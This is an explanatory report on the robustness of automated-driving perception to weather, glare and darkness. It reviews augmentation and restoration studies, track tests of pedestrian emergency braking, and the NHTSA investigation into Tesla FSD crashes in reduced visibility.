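Suppose a feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in dry images, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3 in rainy ones. The distance is (8 − 5)² + (3 − 2)² = 10. If adding simulated rain to the dry images changes the feature's mean to 7 and its standard deviation to 3, the distance to real rain falls to 1. The full formula does the same for many features at once and includes the correlations between them.

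The other measure, CMMD, uses features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It adds together the average similarity of image pairs within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity of pairs from different sets. CMMD needs fewer images than FID, which mattered because the team had only 43 foggy images from BDD100K.

Within BDD100K, the FID between clear and rainy images is 73.6. By this measure, the A-BDD set with strong road reflections and lens drops is almost as close to real rain (62.0) as two samples of real rain are to each other (60.5). But the sets with sun glare are also closer to BDD100K's real rain (65 to 67) than the sets with rain streaks are (77 to 87), possibly because many "rainy" images in BDD100K show only damp streets.

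The distances also show how much the two datasets differ. The most lightly altered overcast set is 97 from ACDC's sunny images, while clear and rainy images are 74 apart within BDD100K and 84 apart within ACDC.

The team also trained a classifier on 4,310 web pictures to recognise fog, rain, snow and sun. It labelled up to 99% of the images in an A-BDD set as fog, compared with at most 43% for foggy images from Albumentations, a free augmentation package. Images were most likely to receive a label if their set was close to real images of that condition and far from real images of the other conditions. The researchers measured this by dividing a set's CMMD distance to each of the other conditions by its distance to the labelled condition, then adding the results. The sum correlated strongly with the share of images that received the label (0.96 for fog, 0.90 for rain and 0.80 for sun glare).

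### What training on A-BDD changed in real rain

Assion and colleagues retrained a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Its score is the mean intersection over union. For each class, this is the number of pixels correctly assigned to the class divided by the number given that class by the network, the label or both, and the results are averaged over 19 classes. A network trained on BDD100K scored 61.4% on that dataset and 50.7% on images of real rain in ACDC.

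The researchers further trained a separate copy of this network on each altered set, for 30 passes through that set's 1,820 images. The table shows the results averaged over the five intensities of each category.

| Training images | Mean FID to ACDC rain | Mean score in real rain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 124.1 | 50.7 | — |
| Rain streaks | 124.2 | 51.8 | 51.4–52.1 |
| Wet street and lens droplets | 122.9 | 51.1 | 50.7–51.6 |
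| Shadow and sun glare | 124.0 | 51.0 | 50.7–51.3 |
| Overcast | 121.2 | 50.9 | 50.3–51.2 |
| Puddles | 121.1 | 50.7 | 50.4–50.8 |
| Dense fog | 146.2 | 50.2 | 49.3–50.7 |
| Rain composition | 145.5 | 49.9 | 48.4–50.8 |

The best set raised the score by 1.4 points, about 13% of the gap between the two datasets. Eleven of the 35 sets lowered the score. The category that imitates rain most completely did worst, and its score fell as the intensity rose.

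Even these small gains are probably overstated. For each set, the researchers kept the best of the 30 passes, judged on the same ACDC images used for the final score. Picking the highest of 30 fluctuating scores produces an apparent gain even if the training has no effect. They also did not train a copy on the 1,820 unaltered images, which would have shown the effect of extra training alone. The sun glare sets give a rough estimate of that effect, since they do not imitate rain but still raised the score by 0.3 points on average. Rain streaks raised it by 0.8 points more than sun glare did.

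The distances were useful for identifying harmful sets but not for finding the best one. Over all 35 sets, the correlation between FID and score was −0.77, so sets further from real rain tended to do worse. Most of this correlation came from a few very distant sets of dense fog and heavy mixed rain. Among the 26 sets with an FID below 130, the correlation was about +0.2. The best set was slightly further from ACDC's rain than BDD100K's own training images were. A developer could use FID to discard unrealistic sets, then train on the rest to compare them.

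Assion and colleagues did not test the retrained networks on real fog or glare, so the low scores of the dense fog sets don't show that training on them is useless for real fog. They also did not train an object detector. Gray and colleagues' photographs of traffic signs in sun glare would allow a direct test of whether training with simulated sun helps in real glare.

### Three remedies on the same real images

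In *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (2024), Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues compared simulated weather, real bad-weather images and restoration. They trained versions of YOLOv5 to find vehicles and people in BDD100K images and tested them on real images of fog, rain and snow from another dataset, DAWN.

Three methods simulated the weather. The first used formulas to add fog that thickens with distance and streaks made from blurred noise. The second used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. The third, style transfer, changes an image step by step until its textures resemble those of a weather photograph. Each method produced about 1,000 images per type of weather, and people rechecked the labels.

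To test restoration, the researchers ran 17 published methods on the test images and gave the restored images to the detector trained on images without bad weather. The table shows mAP. Except in the last row, every detector was trained with the same basic augmentation, which moved, resized, mirrored and combined images.

| Remedy | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.472 |
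| Real bad-weather images added | 0.506 | 0.469 | 0.505 |
| Formula-based weather added | 0.502 | 0.452 | 0.493 |
| GAN weather added | 0.497 | 0.476 | 0.484 |
| Style-transfer weather added | 0.517 | 0.488 | 0.492 |
| Restoration, median method | 0.484 | 0.459 | 0.458 |
| Restoration, best method | 0.508 | 0.473 | 0.477 |
| No weather images, but more basic augmentation | 0.519 | 0.506 | 0.487 |

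Gupta and colleagues conclude that training on real images from all kinds of weather works best. Their results support this for snow but not for rain, where adding the real images lowered the score. Averaged over fog, rain and snow, style transfer scores higher than real images (0.499 against 0.493). With the extra basic augmentation, real images score 0.002 higher than style transfer in fog and 0.011 higher in snow, but 0.038 lower in rain.

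The source of the real images may explain why they worked poorly as training data. BDD100K has hardly any fog, and its rain is often light, whereas DAWN was compiled to show severe weather. Real photographs of light rain may prepare a detector for heavy rain less well than simulated heavy rain does.

The most surprising result is in the last row, where adding colour changes, a little blur and blended pairs of images raised the average by 0.019 without any weather images, more than any weather set did. The software applied each of these changes to only about 1% of images. Another recipe with motion blur, defocus and noise did no better, scoring 0.515 in fog, 0.481 in rain and 0.489 in snow. None of the test sets covers blurred images, glare or night, so the experiment can't show how training with blur affects performance on blurred photographs.

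Many of these differences could be due to chance, because DAWN has only 1,000 images across all its conditions and the researchers trained each version once. A lead of 0.002 is no evidence that one version is better, and a lead of 0.01 is weak evidence.

The evidence against restoration is more consistent, since 15 of the 17 methods lowered mAP, the worst from 0.506 to 0.273 in fog. But the comparison puts restoration at a disadvantage, because the detector had not been trained on restored images. *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), a review of haze removal for images taken from above, reports that methods that removed little haze or produced unstable textures lowered a detector's average precision on drone images by 3 to 8 points. However, a detector trained on dehazed images had fewer misses and false alarms than one trained on clear images.

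Newer image generators offer other ways to simulate weather. *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix* (Gurbindo, Brando et al., 2025) uses a model that edits images from written instructions, such as adding fog. The paper tests this method first in the CARLA simulator and then on real images from BDD100K and ACDC, and reports that it made Faster R-CNN and YOLOv10 more robust. *Time to Shine* (Rothmeier et al., 2024) generates whole scenes from text with Midjourney and reports significantly better detection in harsh weather. Scenes generated this way have no existing labels to reuse, so their bounding boxes have to be created separately.

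### Learning from the clean version of a noisy image

Simulated degradation has an advantage that real photographs lack, which is that the clean version of each image exists too. Pham (2026), in *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation*, uses it in training. One detector, the teacher, receives a clean image, while another, the student, receives the same image with added noise. The student learns to minimise

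total loss = detection error + λ × difference between the student's and teacher's internal features,

where λ sets how closely the student has to follow the teacher. After training, the student works alone on degraded images.

Pham trained the YOLO11s detector on 1,500 BDD100K images, with Gaussian noise added to each at three strengths (standard deviations of 15, 25 and 50 grey levels). The table compares student models trained with and without a teacher model.

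| Test images | Without teacher | With teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated noise, used during development | 0.184 | 0.208 |
| Simulated noise, new images | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| Real bad weather and night (ACDC) | 0.117 | 0.136 |

The gain carried over to real images, although the training set contained no simulated fog, rain or darkness. But both students trained on noisy images, so the experiment measures the benefit of the teacher and doesn't show whether training on noisy images works better than training on clean ones. Pham used one random seed and gives no confidence interval for ACDC. For a second detector, RT-DETR-L, the gain on simulated noise was 0.016, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to 0.039, so the true gain could be zero.

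Comparing only the average scores also hides losses. On noisy validation images, the student without a teacher found about 8,100 objects. The student with a teacher missed 976 of these (12%), though it made up for this by finding others. Of the 8,100, it detected 95% of those that the teacher had detected in the clean image, but only 53% of the rest. An update to a vehicle's detector can therefore raise mAP and still miss a pedestrian whom the old version would have found.

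### Why a clearer picture can be harder for a detector

Haze removal illustrates how restoration can go wrong. A common model of a hazy image is

recorded value = true value × t + A × (1 − t),

where t is the share of light that gets through the haze and A is the brightness of the haze itself. Solving for the true value gives

true value = (recorded value − A) ÷ t + A.

In the densest simulated fog in Foggy Cityscapes, the transmittance t, the fraction of an object's light that reaches the camera, is about 0.14 at 100 m. A difference of 50 grey levels between a pedestrian and the road shrinks to 7. Dividing by 0.14 restores the difference to 50 but also raises camera noise from 3 grey levels to 21. The pedestrian looks clearer to a person, although the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged, and the detector receives noise that its training images may never have contained. In Lu's test, noise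 was the most harmful degradation.

Errors in estimating t cause a different problem on clear images. If the software uses t = 0.7 and A = 255 when there is no haze, it converts a grey value of 60 to −24 and a value of 70 to −9. Both are then set to 0, so a person in dark clothes becomes indistinguishable from a dark road. Learned restoration networks can also fill gaps with textures typical of such scenes, which may look good but not match the actual street.

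Kumar and Chadha (2025), in *From Fog to Failure*, observed that haze removal harmed detection on clear images. They placed AOD-Net, a small haze-removal network trained on Foggy Cityscapes, in front of two detectors. In a second version, a fast detector first marks regions likely to contain objects, and haze removal concentrates on those regions. The table shows mAP on Cityscapes streets in the first two columns and on RTTS, a collection of real hazy photographs, in the last.

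| System | Clear | Simulated fog | Real haze |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.564 | 0.485 | 0.666 |
| YOLOv5x with haze removal | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.616 |
| YOLOv5x with region-guided haze removal | 0.490 | 0.615 | 0.530 |
| YOLOv8x | 0.524 | 0.495 | 0.698 |
| YOLOv8x with haze removal | 0.610 | 0.590 | 0.613 |
| YOLOv8x with region-guided haze removal | 0.515 | 0.611 | 0.531 |

Only the region-guided version did worse on clear images, and its score with YOLOv8x fell by only 0.009. Kumar and Chadha suggest that the network had learned to remove haze but not to leave clear images alone. They don't explain why ordinary haze removal raised the scores on clear images. With no haze to remove, it may have changed contrast or colour in a way that helped detection on these streets.

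The last column matters more for driving. Every version of the network that improved on simulated fog did worse on real haze, and the version with the largest improvement also had the largest loss. The same happened on a second dataset of simulated haze, so the network seems to have adapted to one dataset as much as to simulated fog in general.

Kumar and Chadha recommend removing haze only when there is enough of it. *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025) similarly estimates the fog's density and then chooses one of three networks, for light, moderate or heavy fog. It reports higher mAP on both simulated fog and RTTS, so restoration can help on real images when its strength suits the conditions. Restoration may also help in low light, since brightening the night images helped a daytime detector in the DarkDriving experiment.

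### Training the image processing with the detector

Detection error can also guide the image processing. *Image-Adaptive YOLO for Object Detection in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) introduced an early system that does this. For each image, a small network sets the parameters of ordinary filters, such as white balance, sharpening and haze removal, and the filtered image goes to the detector, YOLOv3. Training adjusts the small network and the detector together to reduce detection error, without scoring how the filtered image looks.

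*ERUP-YOLO* (Ogino, Shoji and colleagues, 2024) replaced the set of filters with two. One is a curve that maps each brightness value to a new one, separately for red, green and blue. The other combines each pixel with its neighbours and can imitate both sharpening and haze removal. For augmentation, it used random brightness curves instead of simulated fog for foggy tests and simple darkening for night tests. The training set was everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC, with no real bad weather.

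ERUP-YOLO reached an mAP of 49.8 on the real hazy images in RTTS, compared with 30.8 for a YOLOv3 trained with simulated fog. The YOLOv3 had scored 63.4 on simulated fog, almost as high as its 64.1 on clear images, so its score on simulated fog did not predict its low score on real haze.

Less than half of the 19-point gain came from the filters. Ogino and colleagues also used the random brightness curves to train YOLOv3 and GDIP-YOLO, an earlier system with adjustable filters.

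| Real test images | YOLOv3 | GDIP-YOLO | ERUP-YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze (RTTS) | 49.0 | 47.8 | 49.8 |
| Low light (ExDark) | 48.0 | 47.1 | 49.5 |
| Fog (DAWN) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| Rain (DAWN) | 31.4 | 30.0 | 32.0 |
| Snow (DAWN) | 48.8 | 59.0 | 59.8 |
| Sandstorm (DAWN) | 31.2 | 29.8 | 27.8 |

Plain YOLOv3 trained with the same augmentation comes within 1 point of ERUP-YOLO in haze, fog and rain. ERUP-YOLO's filters make a large difference only in snow, and they make detection worse in sandstorms. Ogino and colleagues found that the brightness curve tends to brighten the whole image, which washes out distant areas that dust or fog has already made bright. A low sun could cause a similar problem, but they did not test glare or blur.

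The random curves probably account for much of the improvement on hazy images, which is encouraging because they are simple and don't imitate any particular weather. However, YOLOv3's score on clear images also rose, from 64.1 to 76.4, so the two training runs may have differed in more than augmentation.

### From better scores to fewer failures on the road

Assion, Gupta, Ogino, Pham and their colleagues all tested their models on separate stored images. A car processes a stream of frames, and its software usually keeps track of an object through a few missed detections. Suppose the software loses track of a pedestrian after five misses in a row. If misses are independent, lowering the miss rate per frame from 30% to 20% cuts the chance of five misses in a row from 0.24% to 0.03%. The benefit on the road would then be much larger than the drop in the per-frame miss rate. But if the sun saturates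 the same pixels for several seconds, the detector misses the pedestrian in every frame and the retraining does not help. A test on separate images cannot distinguish these two cases.

A manufacturer could test the retrained detector with a staged release, in which only some of its cars receive it at first. For a fair comparison, the manufacturer would have to choose those cars at random and change nothing else in the update. It would also need to record light and weather, because a benefit limited to low sun would barely show in an average over all driving.

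The number of failures needed for such a comparison follows from a standard formula. With two groups that drive equally far, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level requires about

failures in the group with the old software = 7.85 × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)²,

where r is the new failure rate divided by the old one. If retraining halves the rate, 47 failures are enough. If it lowers the rate by 10%, the old group has to record about 1,500. With one failure per 100,000 miles in low sun, that would mean 150 million miles of driving into low sun for each group.

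More frequent events, such as unnecessary braking or a driver taking over, can be measured over fewer miles but are less closely related to crashes. Assion and colleagues cite reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles as evidence that perception failures are still a main reason automated driving gets switched off. An analyst would have to know which version of the detector each car was using and what the light was like at the time before crediting a fall in such events to augmentation.

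A manufacturer can also run the new detector in the background while the car drives using the old one. Both detectors receive the same frames, so engineers can list every object that only one of them detects, including losses like the 12% in Pham's experiment. This takes far fewer miles than waiting for failures, but it doesn't show how the car would have behaved with the new detector, because the car never acted on that detector's output.

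## Tests of whole driving systems

A driver-assistance system combines detections from many frames, often with radar data, to decide whether to brake or otherwise respond to something in the car's path. A detector's recall on single images is therefore not enough to estimate the risk of a crash, which also depends on how long the detector misses an object, how far away the object is at the time, and how the rest of the system responds.

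### Ten missed frames in a row

If a detector has a 30% chance of missing a pedestrian in any one frame, the chance of ten misses in a row depends on whether the misses are independent or correlated.

| How the misses arise | Misses per frame | Ten misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Each frame fails independently | 30% | 0.0006% |
| In 20% of encounters, glare hides the pedestrian in all ten frames; in the rest, each frame fails independently 12.5% of the time | 30% | 20% |
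| All ten frames fail together | 30% | 30% |

The first figure is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million, and the last is about 50,000 times as high. All three detectors would have the same recall, 0.7, in a test on separate images.

Tracking software can follow an object through a few independent missed detections. It can't follow a pedestrian the detector has never found, and low sun or dirt on the windscreen can hide someone from the start. Keeping tracks for longer without new detections would bridge longer gaps, but the car would also react for longer to objects that are no longer there.

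If a perception system running at 30 frames per second misses a pedestrian for ten frames, a car at 40 km/h travels 3.7 m in that third of a second. That distance can determine whether the car stops in time when the pedestrian is 10 m away, but it hardly matters at 60 m.

### A simulated car with a damaged camera

Secci and Ceccarelli (2020) ran an early test of persistent failures in *On failures of RGB cameras and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They chose a driving agent over an object detector to see how a lasting fault affects a series of decisions. The agent drove in the CARLA simulator using one front camera and a speed reading. For each image it predicted five points along the car's future path, and a controller turned these into steering, throttle and braking.

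The researchers simulated 31 versions of camera faults and ran the same 150 drives with each one, applying it to every frame. The drives took place in a town with 50 other vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Including the drives with clean images, there were 4,800 drives, or about 160 hours of simulated driving.

The agent collided in 4 of the 150 drives with clean images, in 5 with a single dead pixel and in 6 with faint stripes across the picture. Fully white or black images, a broken lens, ice and blur did the most harm. The blur averaged each pixel over a 12-by-12 square in an image only 384 pixels wide, and it did this much harm even though the agent had trained on blurred images.

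Whether a damaged image is good enough can depend on the driving task. Some drives on straight roads succeeded with a completely black image, because the car rolled forward and nothing was in the way. In the later journal version, Ceccarelli and Secci add that most collisions happened in turns, while the agent could generally still avoid a vehicle directly ahead.

The effect of a fault also depended on the weather. Strong brightening did much more harm at a sunny noon than under dark skies, where the images had room to get brighter. One pattern of ice led to 3 failed drives in sunshine and 22 in the two wetter conditions.

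These results are now mainly of historical interest because they describe one 2019 agent in one simulated town. The researchers left out lens flare because it depends on the sun's position relative to the moving car. They counted drives that ran out of time as safe failures, which favors the agent, since a car that stops in traffic and stays there can also cause a crash.

### Degraded images fed to a real car

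In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) moved this kind of experiment to a public street. A computer in their Volkswagen Passat altered the data from the car's cameras and lidar before the driving software received it. They used 72 alterations, 41 for camera images and 31 for lidar.

The study tested two driving systems. One is a neural network that turns each camera image into a steering command without a separate object detector. The other finds obstacles by grouping lidar points and then plans a path around them. The test street had parked cars, curves and no lane markings, and the car drove at a fixed 20 km/h.

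For each camera alteration, the researchers began at the highest of five severities and moved down until the car completed the route. A drive failed if the car:

- steered too erratically to start;
- turned too little or too much in a bend;
- left the road on a straight stretch;
- hit an obstacle such as a parked car.

They also measured how far the car strayed sideways from normal drives and how much its steering jittered.

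Before the road tests, the researchers applied the same alterations to a 128-second recording of the street and measured how far the steering commands changed. The table compares the camera system's results in the two tests. The middle column shows the mean squared steering error, averaged over the five severities.

| Alteration | Error on the recording | Result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Sun glare | 1.27 | turned too little at levels 3 to 5 |
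| Raindrops | 0.80 | completed at level 5 |
| Darkening | 0.56 | turned too little at level 5 |
| JPEG compression | 0.35 | turned too much at levels 3 to 5 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 0.23 | turned too much at levels 3 to 5 |
| Defocus blur | 0.15 | completed at level 5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | completed at level 5 |
| Motion blur | 0.07 | completed at level 5 |

Raindrops changed the steering commands more than three times as much as frosted-glass blur did, yet the car finished the route with the raindrops and failed with the blur. A recording cannot reproduce the cause of this difference in outcome, because the next frame stays the same even if the network steers wrongly. On the road, a steering error moves the car, so the next image shows the street from the wrong position. At 20 km/h, a heading that is off by 2 degrees carries the car 0.6 m sideways in three seconds, but brief errors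 in opposite directions may cancel out.

Across all camera alterations and severities, the rank correlation between error on the recording and failure on the road was 0.56. For the lidar system, the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40. Recorded tests are therefore a rough guide to which alterations are dangerous.

Lambertenghi and colleagues add that none of the five worst camera cases on the recording was among the five worst on the road. This comparison is weaker than it sounds because they appear to have driven each case only once. Each case's failure rate can therefore only be 0% or 100%, and dozens of cases tie for worst. Some of the reversals in the table could also be due to chance for the same reason.

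The ranking differs sharply from that for object detectors. Noise reduced detection performance the most in Lu's test but barely affected this car. Shen and colleagues also found steering least sensitive to blur and noise. A network that follows a street can rely on large shapes such as kerbs and rows of parked cars, whereas a detector has to find a distant pedestrian from a few pixels. A car that stays in its lane when its camera images are noisy may therefore still fail to brake for someone crossing.

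The lidar system does have to find objects, but its detection rate did not predict when it would fail. With one kind of noise, it kept 96% of its detections on the recording but failed on the road at all three strengths. When the researchers thinned out the lidar points, it kept only 74% but completed every drive. During the drives, they saw the system lose and regain parked vehicles between frames. They suggest that even a brief miss can cause a collision, which is plausible but unproven. The system detected at least 94% of vehicles within 5 m, but that figure covers only successful drives.

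The study has no simulated drives, so it cannot show whether a simulator would have predicted the road results better than the recording did. It also leaves out alterations that take too long to compute. A camera image has to be ready within 33 ms, but the fog software needed 288 ms on average, so the road test did not include fog.

### Retraining for real sun, mud and rain

Lambertenghi and colleagues also retrained the steering network after adding one altered copy of each training image to the original set. They then drove both versions in real conditions, three times each, alternating between them. The table shows how many drives each version completed.

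| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In sun glare, all three drives with the original network ended in a collision, two of them within the first 14% of the route. This is unusually direct evidence that training on simulated degradation can prevent failures under real degradation. The improvement is far larger than the one Assion and colleagues measured on photographs of real rain.

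The narrow training set probably explains much of the difference. The original network had learned from 150 drives along this one street, which included little unusual light, so it had a lot to gain from altered copies. A network trained on thousands of varied streets would probably gain less. The researchers also tested both networks on the street used for training, although in a different season, and trained only one network of each kind. The result needs repeating on an unfamiliar road, and with a system that has to detect pedestrians.

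### Automatic braking in the dark

*Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), by the American motoring association AAA, reports track tests of four production cars driven at 40 km/h toward an adult dummy crossing the road at walking pace. The night tests used low beams and no street lights. The test driver released the accelerator after a warning but did not brake. Each car made five runs per condition, and the table shows in how many the car avoided the dummy.

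| Car | Day | Night | Night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 night runs. The 2019 versions of the same models hit it in all 16 of their night runs and gave no warning.

The test separates the effect of darkness from that of the scene far better than road photographs can, because the car, the dummy and its path stay the same by day and at night. It also shows how late detection turns into a collision. At 40 km/h, a car braking at 1 g needs

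stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 11.1² ÷ (2 × 9.8) ≈ 6.3 m.

In daylight, the Accord began to brake between 11.2 and 11.7 m from the dummy. At night, it began to brake at 9.9 m and 8.9 m in two runs and stopped more than a metre short of the dummy. In a third night run, it began to brake at 5.9 m and hit the dummy at 17.5 km/h. Compared with braking at 11.4 m, which is within the daytime range, this was a delay of half a second, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second.

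In the other two night runs, the Accord gave no warning and hit the dummy at full speed. Independent misses from frame to frame would be very unlikely to produce that result, so the cause must have lasted through the whole approach. AAA measured only warnings, braking and impacts, so its results do not show whether the camera image was too dark or the software detected the dummy with too little confidence to act.

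Much besides lighting affected the Tesla's results, so its better score at night does not show that darkness helps the camera. By day, its automatic brakes never came on for the dummy in ordinary clothes. The car slowed only through regenerative braking when the driver lifted off the accelerator, and in two runs it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h.

Five runs also leave a wide margin of error. A car that avoids the dummy only 55% of the time would still avoid it in all five runs in one series out of 20. The true margin is wider, since all five runs share the same track, dummy and headlights.

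### Street lighting, headlights and clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, introduced a nighttime rating for automatic pedestrian braking in 2022. Carrier Management (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top grade and more than half got the lowest grade or no credit. According to IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, most cars with the second-best grade avoided a crossing pedestrian when using their high beams but struggled with low beams.

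IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives results at measured light levels. Three 2023 cars approached a dummy crossing the road at 25 mph (40 km/h). The table shows how much each car slowed on average when the dummy wore black. US guidance recommends 20 lux for a crosswalk.

| Car | Low beams, no street light | Low beams, 10 lux | Low beams, 20 lux | High beams, no street light |
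|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | 0% | 9% | 39% | 40% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 30% | 31% | 84% | 68% |
| Subaru Forester | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

More light helped the Honda and the Mazda slow for a dummy in dark clothing, but it did not always help with other clothing. When the dummy wore white, the Honda lost 95% of its speed at 10 lux but only 62% at 20 lux. With reflective strips on the dummy's limbs, neither car slowed at any light level. The strips reflect headlight beams back toward the car and may break up the outline of a person, but IIHS says the cause is unclear.

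The CR-V had earned the second-best grade in the standard night test, in which the dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. With its low beams on, the car did not react to the same dummy dressed all in black. A good result in one staged test may therefore not hold when the pedestrian wears different clothes.

Having radar does not explain which cars did well. Neither AAA nor IIHS lists each car's sensors, but Tesla stopped fitting radar to the Model 3 in North America in 2021 and Subaru's system relies on a pair of forward cameras, while Honda combines a camera with radar. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* reports that no single type of technology did better than the others in earlier tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness.

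### Glare enters the European rating

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, added more variation to its tests in 2026. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues) explains that a system tuned to a few fixed test points can score well and still perform worse when the test changes in small, realistic ways. MathWorks, whose software simulates the tests, lists four pedestrian scenarios that run both by day and at night.

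The new rating adds "robustness layers", which are changes such as a different starting position, a parked car near the pedestrian, or glare. For frontal collisions, the layers together make up about 10% of the score, so a car that fails only in glare loses few points.

A working draft reproduced by Palao and colleagues lists low sun as a possible condition for most frontal collision scenarios. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026), updated in July, is narrower and contains two glare tests, both at night under street lights. In each, a stationary car in the next lane faces the test vehicle with its low beams on, 1.5 to 2.5 m beyond the pedestrian's path. The pedestrian crosses from the far side of the road in one test and from the near side in the other.

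This arrangement puts a real light source close to the pedestrian in the image, unlike the randomly placed glare discs in many simulated tests. But neither test includes a low sun. Headlights are far weaker, and at night the camera sets its exposure for a dark street.

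## Crashes and investigations of vehicles in use

Track tests fix the light, the speed and the pedestrian's path, while crashes on public roads involve ordinary drivers and uncontrolled weather. Crashes are therefore the best evidence of whether the weaknesses found on a track injure people. They are also harder to interpret than track tests, because investigators learn almost nothing about drives that end without a crash.

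### Pedestrian crashes by light condition

For its study *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark*, IIHS used data from nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes to compare cars from model years 2017 to 2020 with and without automatic pedestrian braking. Cars with the feature had a 27% lower pedestrian crash rate. Their odds of hitting a pedestrian were 32% lower in daylight and 33% lower under street lights at dawn, dusk or night. The feature made no difference on unlit roads in the dark.

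Nobody records how many miles each car drives on unlit roads, so analysts cannot calculate a simple crash rate by light condition. Instead, they compare pedestrian crashes with a kind of crash that the feature cannot affect, such as being hit from behind. The table shows the method with invented numbers, chosen to give the daylight and unlit results.

| Light | Pedestrian braking | Pedestrian crashes | Hit from behind | Ratio |
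|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | no | 50 | 500 | 0.100 |
| Daylight | yes | 34 | 500 | 0.068 |
| Dark, unlit | no | 20 | 200 | 0.100 |
| Dark, unlit | yes | 30 | 300 | 0.100 |

On unlit roads, the cars with automatic braking hit more pedestrians than the cars without it (30 against 20). But other cars also hit the cars with automatic braking more often, which suggests that they were driven there more. The ratio corrects for that difference.

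Darkness may not explain the whole result, because unlit roads tend to be fast and IIHS also found no benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more. But speed alone can't account for the failure in the dark, since the 2019 cars in AAA's track tests hit the dummy in every night run at only 40 km/h. The crash data come from cars of about the same age. The 2024 and 2025 models that AAA tested did better, so newer cars may show more benefit on unlit roads.

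### From four crashes to nine

Glare and fog are too rare in crash records for a comparison of this kind, and most of the evidence on them comes from one federal investigation. It concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla driver-assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras and steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety, opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024 after receiving four reports of Teslas that crashed with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. Each car had entered an area of poor visibility, caused by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian and another injured someone, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024). NHTSA received the reports under its Standing General Order,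 which requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that happen with driver assistance in use.

On March 18, 2026, the agency closed this preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, EA26002. Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters, describes an engineering analysis as a required step before NHTSA can pursue a recall. The number of crashes in the case had grown to nine, with one death and one injury, and the number of vehicles had grown from about 2.4 million to 3.2 million. NHTSA learned of seven of the crashes through Standing General Order or media reports and of the other two from Tesla. Its *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no consumer complaints.

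Tesla's degradation detection system is software for warning drivers of poor camera visibility. The central finding of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) is that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, this software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until "immediately before the crash occurred".

A warning one second before impact is almost useless, because a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit the obstacle before braking. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the obstacle is 30 m away when the warning comes. The car would travel 45 m before the driver braked, then another 64 m before stopping at a deceleration of 7 m/s².

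Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many there were or make clear whether they are among the nine. This finding can't be assumed to apply to the whole case, since one of the original four crashes involved a pedestrian.

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla reported it on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. Tesla concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, and did not identify a possible effect on the other six. When NHTSA opened its engineering analysis, it raised concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse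 six more recent incidents that might be related.

### Failing to see and failing to warn

NHTSA changed its description of the suspected defect during the case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), a letter to Tesla, defines the defect as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately" to reduced visibility. By 2026, NHTSA described it as a failure of the degradation detection system to identify the problem and warn the driver. The newer description sets a lower standard for FSD, because a camera system that cannot see in fog could meet it by warning the driver early enough.

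Crash reports are a poor way to tell these two failures apart, because a crash usually needs both.

| | Driver gets a timely warning | No warning, or a late one |
|---|---|---|
| FSD detects the vehicle ahead | unnecessary warning | normal driving |
| FSD misses the vehicle ahead | driver can brake | crash likely |

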